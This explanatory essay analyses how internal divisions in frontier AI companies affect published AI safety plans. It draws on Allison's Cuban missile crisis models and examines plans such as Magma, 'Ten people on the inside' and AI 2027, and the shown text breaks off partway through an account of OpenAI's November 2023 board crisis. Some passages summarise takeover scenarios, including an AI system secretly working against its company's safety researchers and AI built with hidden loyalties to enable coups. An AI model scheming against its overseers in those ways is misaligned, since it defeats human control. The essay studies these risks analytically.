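# How divided are frontier AI companies, and what that means for AI safety plans

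## What it means to treat a company as one decision-maker

Safety plans often contain sentences like "the company delays release until the model is safe." A safety plan is a published account of what an AI developer should do, or commits to doing, to avoid catastrophe from advanced AI. Some safety plans are nearcasts, which assume that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. The company is a frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. The sentence treats the company as one decision-maker, but a large company is made up of many people, and the sentence doesn't specify which of them would delay the release.

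Suppose that three weeks before a launch, a member of the evaluation team finds that a new AI system gives real help with a dangerous task. She can write this up, but she probably cannot stop the launch. Her report goes to the release review, the internal process for deciding whether to deploy a model. Her manager argues for a delay, and a product leader who has promised customers a date argues against one. The chief executive hears both and decides. The directors may learn of the dispute a month later, or never. If the launch slips, saying that "the company" delayed it will be accurate but will leave out nearly everything an outsider would need to predict the next case.

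The one-actor model is the assumption that a company has a single consistent set of aims and chooses the best way to achieve them. Whether this simplification is harmful depends on who the people in the company are and how they reach decisions.

### The parties

The board of directors holds formal authority, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This gives the directors a legal reason to consider safety even when it costs money. But directors usually meet only a few times a year and get most of their information from the managers they supervise. The chief executive controls budgets, hiring and computing time day to day, and usually decides the launch date.

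Research leaders choose what to train and at what scale. Product leaders turn the result into products that customers pay for. Both tend to gain standing when a capable system ships. Safety staff test systems for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and advise on release. Some may also have stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run or a release rather than only advise against it, but this has to be checked at each company because job titles don't establish it.

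Most employees belong to none of these groups. They write code, sell, recruit or keep the computers running. Many own shares and so have a stake in growth, and many could find work at a rival, which gives them some leverage over their managers. Investors supply the capital for the next, larger training run. Some have board seats or contractual rights, while others can only decline to invest again. The groups also overlap, since a founder may be a director, a research leader and a large shareholder.

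### Three explanations of one blockade

The best-known account of how to analyze a divided decision-maker comes from the study of governments. The political scientist Graham Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, took a single act, the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, and explained it three times over, each time from different assumptions about what a government is. He expanded the argument into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. The three sets of assumptions are the one-actor model, the routine model and the bargaining model. (His own labels were rational policy, organizational process and bureaucratic politics.)

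On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, known as the Executive Committee or ExCom, who spent a week discussing the options. On October 22 he announced a blockade. Why did he choose a blockade over an air strike or an invasion?

An analyst who uses the one-actor model asks what goal the blockade served. The model treats the government as one agent, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each. ExCom weighed six courses. Doing nothing would have destroyed the credibility of American commitments. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missiles, and a secret approach to Castro was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have meant American soldiers fighting 20,000 Soviet ones. An air strike would have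 taken at least 500 sorties and killed Russians. The blockade was firm without being rash, it left the next move to Khrushchev, and any clash would come in the Caribbean, where a naval fight suited the United States best. The analyst concludes that the United States chose the blockade because it was the best way to achieve its goal, and infers that goal from the choice itself.

In the conference version of the same paper, Allison (1968) described this model as a productive shorthand that turns unwieldy detail into manageable packages. He worried that it is too easy to use. An imaginative analyst can construct a rationale for any act, so finding one does little to show that it produced the act. He also noticed a disguised form of the same model, in which the analyst admits that there were hawks and doves and then explains the outcome by the aims of whichever side won. Someone who explains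 a hasty AI release by saying that "the commercial side won" is doing this, because the explanation mentions two actors but relies on the aims of only one.

The routine model explains an organization's acts by its standing procedures and by what its units notice and pass on. During the Cuban missile crisis, most of ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for massive action against Cuba. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners called for extensive bombing. On October 21 the commander of Tactical Air Forces told Kennedy that he could guarantee no better than ninety percent effectiveness. A careful check in the second week of the crisis found that moving and reassembling one of these missiles took six days. The planners then worked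 out a surgical strike, but the blockade was already under way. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade largely because the manuals' classification had ruled out the strike he preferred.

The bargaining model is the view that an organization's acts result from bargaining among people with different aims and different power. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had staked his authority on the assertion that Cuba held no offensive missiles, and congressional elections were weeks away, so doing nothing was of no use to him. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, first argued that the missiles made little strategic difference, then took up the blockade as a fallback when he understood that the president wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, likened a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor, which made it hard for the president to order one without doing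 what his brother had condemned. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, joined them. Kennedy trusted these three more than any other advisers, including those pressing for a strike, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA director John McCone. Robert Kennedy later recalled that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have blown up.

Both of these last explanations involve the mistaken Air Force estimate. Routines explain how the estimate arose, and bargaining explains how the blockade's supporters could use it to feed the president's doubts. Nobody tested it during the crucial week. An analyst can therefore use one model to explain what another takes as given, rather than treating them as strict rivals.

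Two more of Allison's ideas apply to companies with little change. The first is the action channel, a regular way of handling a type of issue that settles in advance who takes part and with what advantages. A release review is an action channel, and safety staff who join it a week before launch have less influence than those who join before training begins, even if they make the same argument. The second is that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that people's positions on an issue depend on their jobs. This puts a head of safety at an AI company under much the same strain as the Secretary of State in Allison's example, who is at once the president's adviser, a colleague of other cabinet members and the champion of his own department. If he gives way to the Secretary of Defense, he loses some of his staff's loyalty, but if he fights every battle for them, the president stops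 listening to him.

Companies differ from governments; a chief executive, for example, can dismiss a vice president more easily than a president can reform the Navy. Allison's scheme also has critics. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) concluded that the models need substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found that the 1999 revised edition did not resolve some of the conceptual problems.

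### The firm as a coalition

Much of the routine model came from research on business firms, so moving it from governments to companies is less doubtful than it looks. In "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962), James March described the firm as a group of people with different goals who have to keep negotiating over who belongs and what the firm will pursue. Richard Cyert and March developed this into a full theory in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which Allison credits as a source.

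Cyert and March held that firms rarely resolve their internal conflicts and instead reach a "quasi-resolution". Managers turn each goal into a constraint that some unit has to satisfy well enough, such as holding a certain amount of inventory or keeping a certain market share. The constraints stay fairly stable, which reduces conflict somewhat, but nobody has decided which goal takes priority when two conflict. According to Allison, these constraints are usually orders to avoid roughly specified discomforts and disasters.

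Firms cope with unresolved conflicts between goals by attending to the goals one at a time. In Cyert and March's example, a firm under pressure both to smooth production and to satisfy customers does first one and then the other. Each problem goes to the unit most concerned with it, which applies the constraints it cares about. At an AI company, product leaders might rush out a system in the spring to answer a competitor, and safety staff might get the budget they had long requested in the summer, after an embarrassing failure. An outsider who wants to know whether the company puts safety ahead of speed will find good evidence for both answers. On this theory, the question has no answer until the company faces a single decision that involves both goals.

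Money can delay open conflict between groups inside a company. Cyert and March used the term "slack" for resources beyond what a firm needs to keep its coalition together. A firm with plenty of slack can give every group part of what it wants. Frontier AI companies raise very large sums, which should help, but they are also short of computing power, and safety experiments compete with training the next system for the same chips. If Cyert and March are right, open conflict is most likely when computing power is scarce or a funding round fails, and years of good relations beforehand are weak evidence of how the groups will behave then.

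### Leaving and objecting

People who lose an argument inside an organization have two main responses, which the economist Albert Hirschman named in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving, and voice is objecting from within. Hirschman later restated voice, in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, as complaining while remaining a member, in the hope of improving matters.

Voice (complaining) conveys more information than exit (leaving). The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) illustrates this with a restaurant. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has made the point clearly, though she may ignore it. A diner who stops coming has acted more forcefully, but the owner cannot tell whether the hamburger was the reason. Leaving also rules out complaining later, while a diner who complains can still leave. A safety researcher who resigns without explanation is like the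 second diner. Colleagues may attribute the resignation to pay, exhaustion or a better offer, and the researcher will not be at the next release review.

Loyalty delays exit, and it can also strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to a committed member who might still leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats the relation between exit and voice as a game. Exit causes losses, which leaders can prevent by choosing a policy that the members will accept. Preventing those losses creates a surplus, and voice gives the members a share of it. Acquiring voice also takes resources, so members will not always think it worthwhile. Employees whose departure would do the leaders little harm therefore have little bargaining power, however good their arguments. By this reasoning, a small safety team is in a weak position on its own, but a much stronger one if the engineers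 who train the systems would leave with it.

In his scheme, Hirschman made the hopeful assumption that governments and firms would heed what they heard, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* observes. Someone has to find out whether this is true of a frontier AI company.

### What would count as evidence

The three models lead to different expectations about who knows of a danger, who decides what to do about it, and whether a promise still holds after personnel change.

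| Question | One-actor model | Routine model | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | The people who decide know whatever the staff know. | The unit that ran the test knows. Others get a summary, on the usual schedule. | Each party knows a part and passes on what helps its case. |
| Who decides? | It hardly matters, since anyone in the post would choose alike. | Whoever the procedure names, from options that units have already prepared. | Whichever coalition has the power at that moment. |
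| Does a promise survive new personnel? | Yes, while keeping it serves the company's aims. | Yes, if staff have built it into budgets, checklists and schedules. | Only if the newcomers want it or someone else can enforce it. |

The useful evidence about who knows is when staff got a worrying test result and when the chief executive and directors saw it. Delay alone does not show whether the cause was routine or bargaining. In September 1962, a CIA agent's report of seeing a Soviet missile in Cuba took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, which was the routine delay. That same month, McCone sent telegrams from his honeymoon saying he suspected such missiles were coming. His deputy, knowing that the president had received the idea coldly, was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the agency. This was bargaining, because the delay fell on the unwelcome message in particular. An investigator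 at an AI company would want to know whether good news about a system travels upward as slowly as bad news.

Whoever makes the decision is limited to the options the organization has prepared. Allison remarks that Tsar Nicholas in 1914 could order full mobilization or none, because the Russian army had no procedure for anything in between. If a company's staff have prepared only to launch on the scheduled date or cancel outright, the chief executive cannot yet choose to delay until the launch is safe, even if a written plan calls for it. A prepared procedure for a delay, with someone assigned to carry it out and money set aside for the lost weeks, would be evidence that the option is real. The routine model also implies a simple forecasting rule that is hard to beat, which is that the next release will go much as the last one did. Big departures are more likely after a conspicuous failure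 or a long shortage of money.

Promises are the best test of whether a company acts as one decision-maker. Many concern a safety framework, a company's own policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and names who decides. The executive who championed the framework might leave. If the evaluations continue on schedule under a successor who cares less about them, routine is sustaining them. If they lapse within months while the market and the technology stay much the same, the promise reflected one person's bargaining position within the company. If they lapse when a rival pulls ahead, with the same people still in their posts, that supports treating the company as one decision-maker. Real cases will mix these explanations. The executive may well leave because the rival pulled ahead, so the order of events matters a great deal.

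Allison made a forecast of this kind about when North Vietnam would surrender. An analyst using the one-actor model would say that nations surrender when a war's costs outweigh its benefits. In all five cases Allison had examined, the government surrendered later than that. He explained that people whose careers are tied to a war rarely conclude that it is not worth fighting, so governments surrender only after power shifts to colleagues who had long doubted the war. He expected Hanoi to surrender after new leaders took over, rather than after the existing ones changed their minds. Hanoi never surrendered, so the forecast went untested, and five cases is a small sample. But the people who built a training program would face a similar difficulty in keeping a promise to halt it, so an outsider assessing that promise should find out who would have to admit that the effort had been a mistake.

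Evidence for the bargaining model is the hardest to get. An analyst can apply the one-actor model using press releases, which may partly explain its popularity, whereas Allison admits that the bargaining model often requires more information than anyone has. Insiders' recollections help, but those insiders took part in the bargaining they describe. Sorensen, for example, recorded that Kennedy had overruled the Navy and had the blockade line drawn closer to Cuba. Allison compared that account with the time and place at which an American destroyer's crew boarded the first ship, and worked out that the destroyer must have been waiting on the Navy's original line, 500 miles out.

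## How published safety plans describe the AI developer

Several detailed plans for handling advanced AI concern a company that does not exist. The researcher Ajeya Cotra called it Magma, and Holden Karnofsky made it the main character of a series of posts in 2022, when he was co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. (He had moved to Anthropic by the time Robert Wiblin interviewed him about work in AI safety.)

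### Magma

Nobody knows when transformative AI, meaning AI that would dramatically speed up science and technology, will arrive, and an action that helps in one version of the future may do harm in another. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, therefore proposed planning as if it will arrive soon, in a world much like today's. He called this nearcasting, after the "nowcasts" that election forecasters use to estimate who would win today. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, but it gives planners a concrete decision to reason about and focuses on the futures that leave the least time to prepare.

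In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within a year. They can also delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime, because Magma's lead is large enough or its closest rivals are cautious enough.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a choice facing Magma, a hypothetical AI company. If Magma deploys a system whose goals differ from the intended ones, that system may disempower humanity. Karnofsky calls this action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy something worse, which he calls inaction risk.

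Magma trains its systems on human feedback across many kinds of task, rewarding honesty and a willingness to accept correction along with good results. It constantly tests whether this works, and if it finds a serious threat, it uses the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. It delays deployment until it trusts a system, then deploys it widely to find security holes, speed up research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and help governments monitor agreements. It negotiates deals with rivals, including mergers, and shares sensitive findings only with the cautious ones. Karnofsky also invents an international agency, IAIA, which monitors every project like Magma's and may be able to shut down dangerous ones. As a last resort, Magma and the agency urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, by force if necessary.

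Karnofsky assigns nearly all of this to "Magma". When he introduces inaction risk, he imagines "Magma's leadership" deciding, as if it were one person, not to build anything so dangerous.

He acknowledges two simplifications. He writes only about the leading developer, "purely for convenience", because he would give other developers largely the same advice. He also assumes that Magma and the agency are both "good actors", in practice as well as in intention, and that each sees the other that way. He thinks this rosy assumption is the right way to bring out many possible strategies. Without it, he says, Magma would rely less on the agency, and the agency might turn against Magma. Both simplifications concern relations between organizations. Dropping the assumption that Magma itself is united would change the plan more, because the delay, the deals and the public warnings all require people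 inside the company to make sacrifices.

Karnofsky also points out that in the nearcast, Magma faces one enormous decision about one powerful system, whereas a real company may be making its twentieth decision of the year, about a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last. He recommends studying the enormous decision first because it is easier to picture. But different people would probably make the two kinds of decision. A chief executive and a board will find time for a choice that could end the world, while the twentieth release of the year will go through the usual procedure, and the routine model predicts that it will turn out much like the nineteenth.

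*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, proposes an alternative plan that demands still more of Magma. Leading companies would sign agreements to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, no matter who built it, and Magma might withhold a fairly well-aligned system because a rival's was better aligned. This is sensible for a company whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. At a real company, product leaders and investors would have to accept losing customers and money to a competitor.

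### A developer with one objective

Josh Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) borrows Magma and makes its unity explicit, describing a responsible developer with "the sole objective" of minimizing the risk that AI, or people using it, will take over, even if this requires dangerous actions. Clymer offers the plan as a rough playbook and doesn't intend anyone to enforce it.

At first, Magma builds more capable systems about as fast as it can. It spends something on safety, but not enough to slow it by more than about 5%, because Clymer judges that scaling does little harm at this stage. Once AI has sped up the company's own software research roughly threefold, Magma's priorities change and it steers toward one of three outcomes. It can hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its human researchers. It can join a long coordinated pause, which Clymer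 prefers if other developers will agree to one. Or it can slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it, which he calls "self-destruction" and recommends mainly to a company that is already behind. Slowing down alone would free resources for safety and make the company's warnings more believable.

A company with a single objective can change direction like this as soon as the facts change. A real company would have spent the fast years signing customers, hiring people to serve them and raising money from investors who expect growth, and it would need the consent of all these people to slow down. Allison based his forecast about Hanoi on the same difficulty. The assumption of unity therefore matters much more in the second half of Clymer's plan than in the first, where Magma does what most of its staff and investors would want anyway.

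A real AI company can be divided over whether to speed up or slow down. On one Sunday in September 2026, OpenAI published a post on how it was using AI to accelerate its own AI research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Research output and research speed are different measures, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI had reached Clymer's threefold mark, but the figure is close enough to make the change of direction a practical question. Under Clymer's plan, Magma would now be deciding whether to slow down. At OpenAI, a senior scientist had used voice by publicly arguing for a slowdown, but an outsider would still need to know who had the authority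 to order one.

### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, drew heavily on Karnofsky's analysis for a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*. By January 2025 he was planning for a much less cooperative company. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a developer that pays lip service to the dangers of AI but does not take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. He thought this situation "scarily plausible" and worried that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

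The ten have some freedom because many startups let anyone willing to do a job do it. They keep that freedom only as long as firing them would be more trouble for the company than tolerating them. Their safety measures must therefore use few of the company's resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of its computing power. The measures must also make almost no work for anyone else, since the company will roll back whatever gets in a colleague's way. Any engineer whose work slows down therefore has something close to a veto, even though managers hold the formal authority.

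Shlegeris nevertheless argues that ten such people could reduce the risk substantially. Worried people outside the company would far outnumber those inside it, and they could prepare safety research for the ten to import.

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much the ten could get from the company. One reasoned that ten people out of about a thousand researchers would have a claim to 1% of the computing power. The argument for 3% was that some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's own AI, would appeal to other people for other reasons. A skeptic lowered the estimate to 0.3%, because the company would value the group's work less than that of its other researchers. His main objection was that "approximately zero" useful safety measures would leave everyone else's workflow unchanged, though he later accepted that the ten might manage to monitor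 internal use after the fact. The two sides also made different assumptions about who the ten would be. Ten well-chosen employees, some of them politically shrewd, might accomplish a good deal, while ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not.

Other comments were about what the ten would be able to find out. Managers might divide the company into compartments so that the ten could not see the riskiest work, or a small trusted group might use AI to run a secret project without most employees knowing. A commenter with experience at Google replied that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, and that companies have to work against this. If he is right, the routine model explains most of what the ten would fail to learn, and a well-meaning chief executive would be poorly informed too.

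### Plans sorted by the will to act

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Shlegeris develop these ideas, treated the company's attitude as a variable. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote a different plan for each of several levels of political will to reduce the danger.

In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company is willing to use its lead of two to nine months to reduce misalignment. In Plan D, the company offers little support, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power, much like the ten people Shlegeris describes. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for when almost nobody is trying, where the main task is to create some willingness to try. He estimates the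 risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E.

Those percentages are one person's judgments, and they reflect differences in time as well as attitude. Even so, they imply that what people are willing to do could matter as much as any technical discovery. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which gives a company's staff and leaders a critical role.

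Sorting plans this way is better than assuming a willing company, but it still treats will as something an institution has more or less of. Two companies might contain the same total amount of concern, but in one the chief executive wants to delay a launch and the board does not, while in the other the positions are reversed. In the first, the delay could begin immediately and end with the chief executive's dismissal. In the second, the directors might not hear of the danger until after the launch. A single scale of will would rate the two companies the same, although the bargaining model predicts different outcomes for them.

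### A memo, a leak and a committee

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, centers on a dispute inside a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, by September 2027 an AI system named Agent-4 does most of the company's research, and the human safety researchers find signs that it is working against them. They circulate a memo and, in a series of tense meetings, ask the leadership to shelve Agent-4 and return to its less capable predecessor. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

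In October someone leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes government officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. The worried researchers put their case to the committee, and less worried researchers and executives respond. The chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the committee slows down and one in which it races on.

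*AI 2027* explains that its racing ending was written first, and that a more hopeful branch was then written from roughly the same premises. The technical facts are the same at the point where the endings divide, so whether humans stay in control depends on how a committee decides. That committee exists largely because an employee went to the press.

Some details of the scenario fit together less well. In May 2027, new security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work, which agrees with Gehlbach's model of exit and voice. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, yet in October their protests are enough to save the chief executive's job. The scenario needs some explanation for this, perhaps that employees have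 political influence even after losing their value as workers. It is more consistent about the directors. The humans at OpenBrain can barely follow what their AI systems are doing, and the scenario compares this to the board's relationship with the company.

*AI 2027* was a forecast that featured a quarrelling company. In July 2026 the same team, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation that focuses on cooperating governments. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act to delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal, also called Plan A, as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI development. The plan includes "multiple companies across multiple countries", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, but the two governments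 make the main decision. Moving the decision from a company to a government doesn't solve the problem of internal division, because Allison's divided decision-maker was itself a government. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a "wish list", and a plan of that kind doesn't have to predict who would obstruct it.

One part of the plan does make it less dependent on developers being united internally. Developers would have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier systems, including their training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Outside researchers could then notice a dangerous practice without waiting for an employee's warning to reach company leaders or the press.

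### When a united company is the danger

A unified company is an advantage when its leaders are cautious and honest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. The paper argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later relies on, or a few senior people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. The proposed remedies include rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems.

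Ordinary employees can refuse to help with a seizure of power, which is a safeguard against it. But their ability to refuse could also frustrate a cautious Magma, since engineers could defeat a delay by threatening to leave for a rival. Redesigning a company so that its head can halt everything by decree would probably let that head impose other decisions too.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes dividing authority within a single central project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. Work would also halt at set levels of risk, and the project would need a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage. A board of technical experts would have legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or reject major steps such as training a new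 model. Employees who disagreed would have formal ways to say so. A working version would have to settle how long a pause called by staff lasts once the board wants to resume.

The texts differ most in what they assume about refusal.

| Text | Who decides | Who can refuse | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Magma's leadership | An outside agency may object | Magma and the agency share the same goal, so serious conflict does not arise |
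| *Planning for extreme AI risks* | Magma, which has one objective | Rival developers can reject a joint pause | Magma hands over to AI or slows down alone |
| *Ten people on the inside* | Managers who care little about misalignment | Any colleague whose work a safety measure slows | The company drops the measure or fires the ten |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | A leading company willing to use its lead | Rivals, by catching up | Safety work ends when the lead runs out |
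| Greenblatt, Plan D | A company with little interest in the risk | Managers, by withholding resources | A small team works with what it has |
| *AI 2027* | The chief executive, then a joint committee | Staff can protest or leak | A leak brings in the government, and the committee chooses |
| Davidson and coauthors | A leader or small group controlling the AI | Staff and soldiers, until AI replaces them | The leader proceeds without them |
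| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | A board with legal authority | Technical staff and leaders can pause work | Dissent goes through formal channels, and the board rules on major steps |

### What a plan can safely hold fixed

Planners have good reasons to use Magma as a model. Every model holds something fixed, and Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he chose his assumptions by starting with the situation that was closest to today's and easiest to visualize, then asking how that picture might be wrong. A willing company is also a useful test case. If no sequence of steps would keep Magma safe, a company whose leaders are fighting one another is unlikely to do better with the same tools, so Magma's success is something like an upper limit on what a real developer could achieve. A writer advising a chief executive may also reasonably assume that the reader wants to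 follow the advice.

If we replace Magma with a divided company to test whether the simplification is harmless, much of the advice stays the same. Clymer urges Magma to start preparing strong security early, with help from government agencies, which is good advice whichever faction runs the company. Karnofsky's list of the properties a safe AI system should have applies equally well.

The advice to delay is more fragile. Karnofsky's 6 to 24 months is the time that rivals would allow Magma. A real company also has an internal limit, which depends on how long its chief executive can keep the support of investors, product leaders and impatient researchers, and the usable delay is the shorter of the two. If rivals allow a year but internal support lasts only three months, a plan with nine months of testing would fail before anyone learned whether the tests worked. To estimate the internal limit,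 planners can at least start with companies' safety frameworks, which name some of the people and committees that approve a release, as AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes.

A planner can safely treat a condition as fixed if the plan itself won't change it. A developer's willingness to stop often doesn't qualify, because some plans would change it. Clymer assumes that in under three years Magma will have AI able to replace its top researchers, and that it will scale at close to full speed for much of that time. By then, Magma would have new customers and investors to satisfy, and some of the people who would have argued for slowing down might have left. Even if Magma's founders sincerely intended to stop, the decision would fall to the company as it was by then.

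## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court overturned their decision, but they still lost. The episode is therefore a good test of how much formal authority matters inside a frontier AI company.

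Much of the evidence comes from a separate dispute, the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns a rival, xAI, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath, in depositions in 2025 and at a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers wanted to make the old board look careless, so each side brought out facts that the other would not have raised.

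### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a for-profit company in which investors and staff could hold stakes, but left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not to making money for investors. OpenAI (2019) said it would cap profits, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the company's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if the stake lost value. A large purple box at the top of the paperwork highlighted this. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

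Karnofsky, who later wrote the Magma plans, sat on that board in 2019. By November 2023 it had six members. Altman worked at the company, as did Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders with no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director in writing, without notice or a meeting. Since Altman and Brockman would object, a majority required all four of the others, so one change of mind would have ended the attempt to remove Altman.

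In a sworn deposition in October 2025, part of which is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. There were not enough votes for it until 2023, after several directors had left in quick succession and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

### The case against Altman

The complaints that reached the board began among Altman's own executives. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of criticisms and apparently gave it to Altman, which at this stage was an ordinary use of voice. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how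 it got there. She wanted to hear his worries directly from him rather than from others.

The outside directors also had grievances, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists several. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

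Sutskever confided in Toner. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported her testimony that this was a starting point for the decision. Sutskever then talked to all three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

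Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked little of the material. For instance, according to the memo, the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo listed other people who could confirm various episodes. Sutskever did not speak to them, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He said it "didn't occur" to him because he fully believed Murati, and that he has since learned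 the importance of firsthand knowledge. The directors were therefore about to act on material that Sutskever had given them but that came largely from Murati. This doesn't make the accusations false, and Murati later made some of them herself under oath.

### Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. Altman found out the next day on a call Sutskever had scheduled the evening before. The board then briefed Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the for-profit subsidiary, but told no other investors, and OpenAI's management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples.

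The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours. Three senior researchers left with him, including Jakub Pachocki, who was chief scientist when he called for a slowdown in 2026.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was there, remembered her putting it even more directly. Her view had some basis in the 2019 documents, since everyone with a stake in the company had signed a statement that it existed to serve the Charter. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that weekend his answer was "definitely" no. The staff listed her remark among their charges against the board in their letter,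 according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

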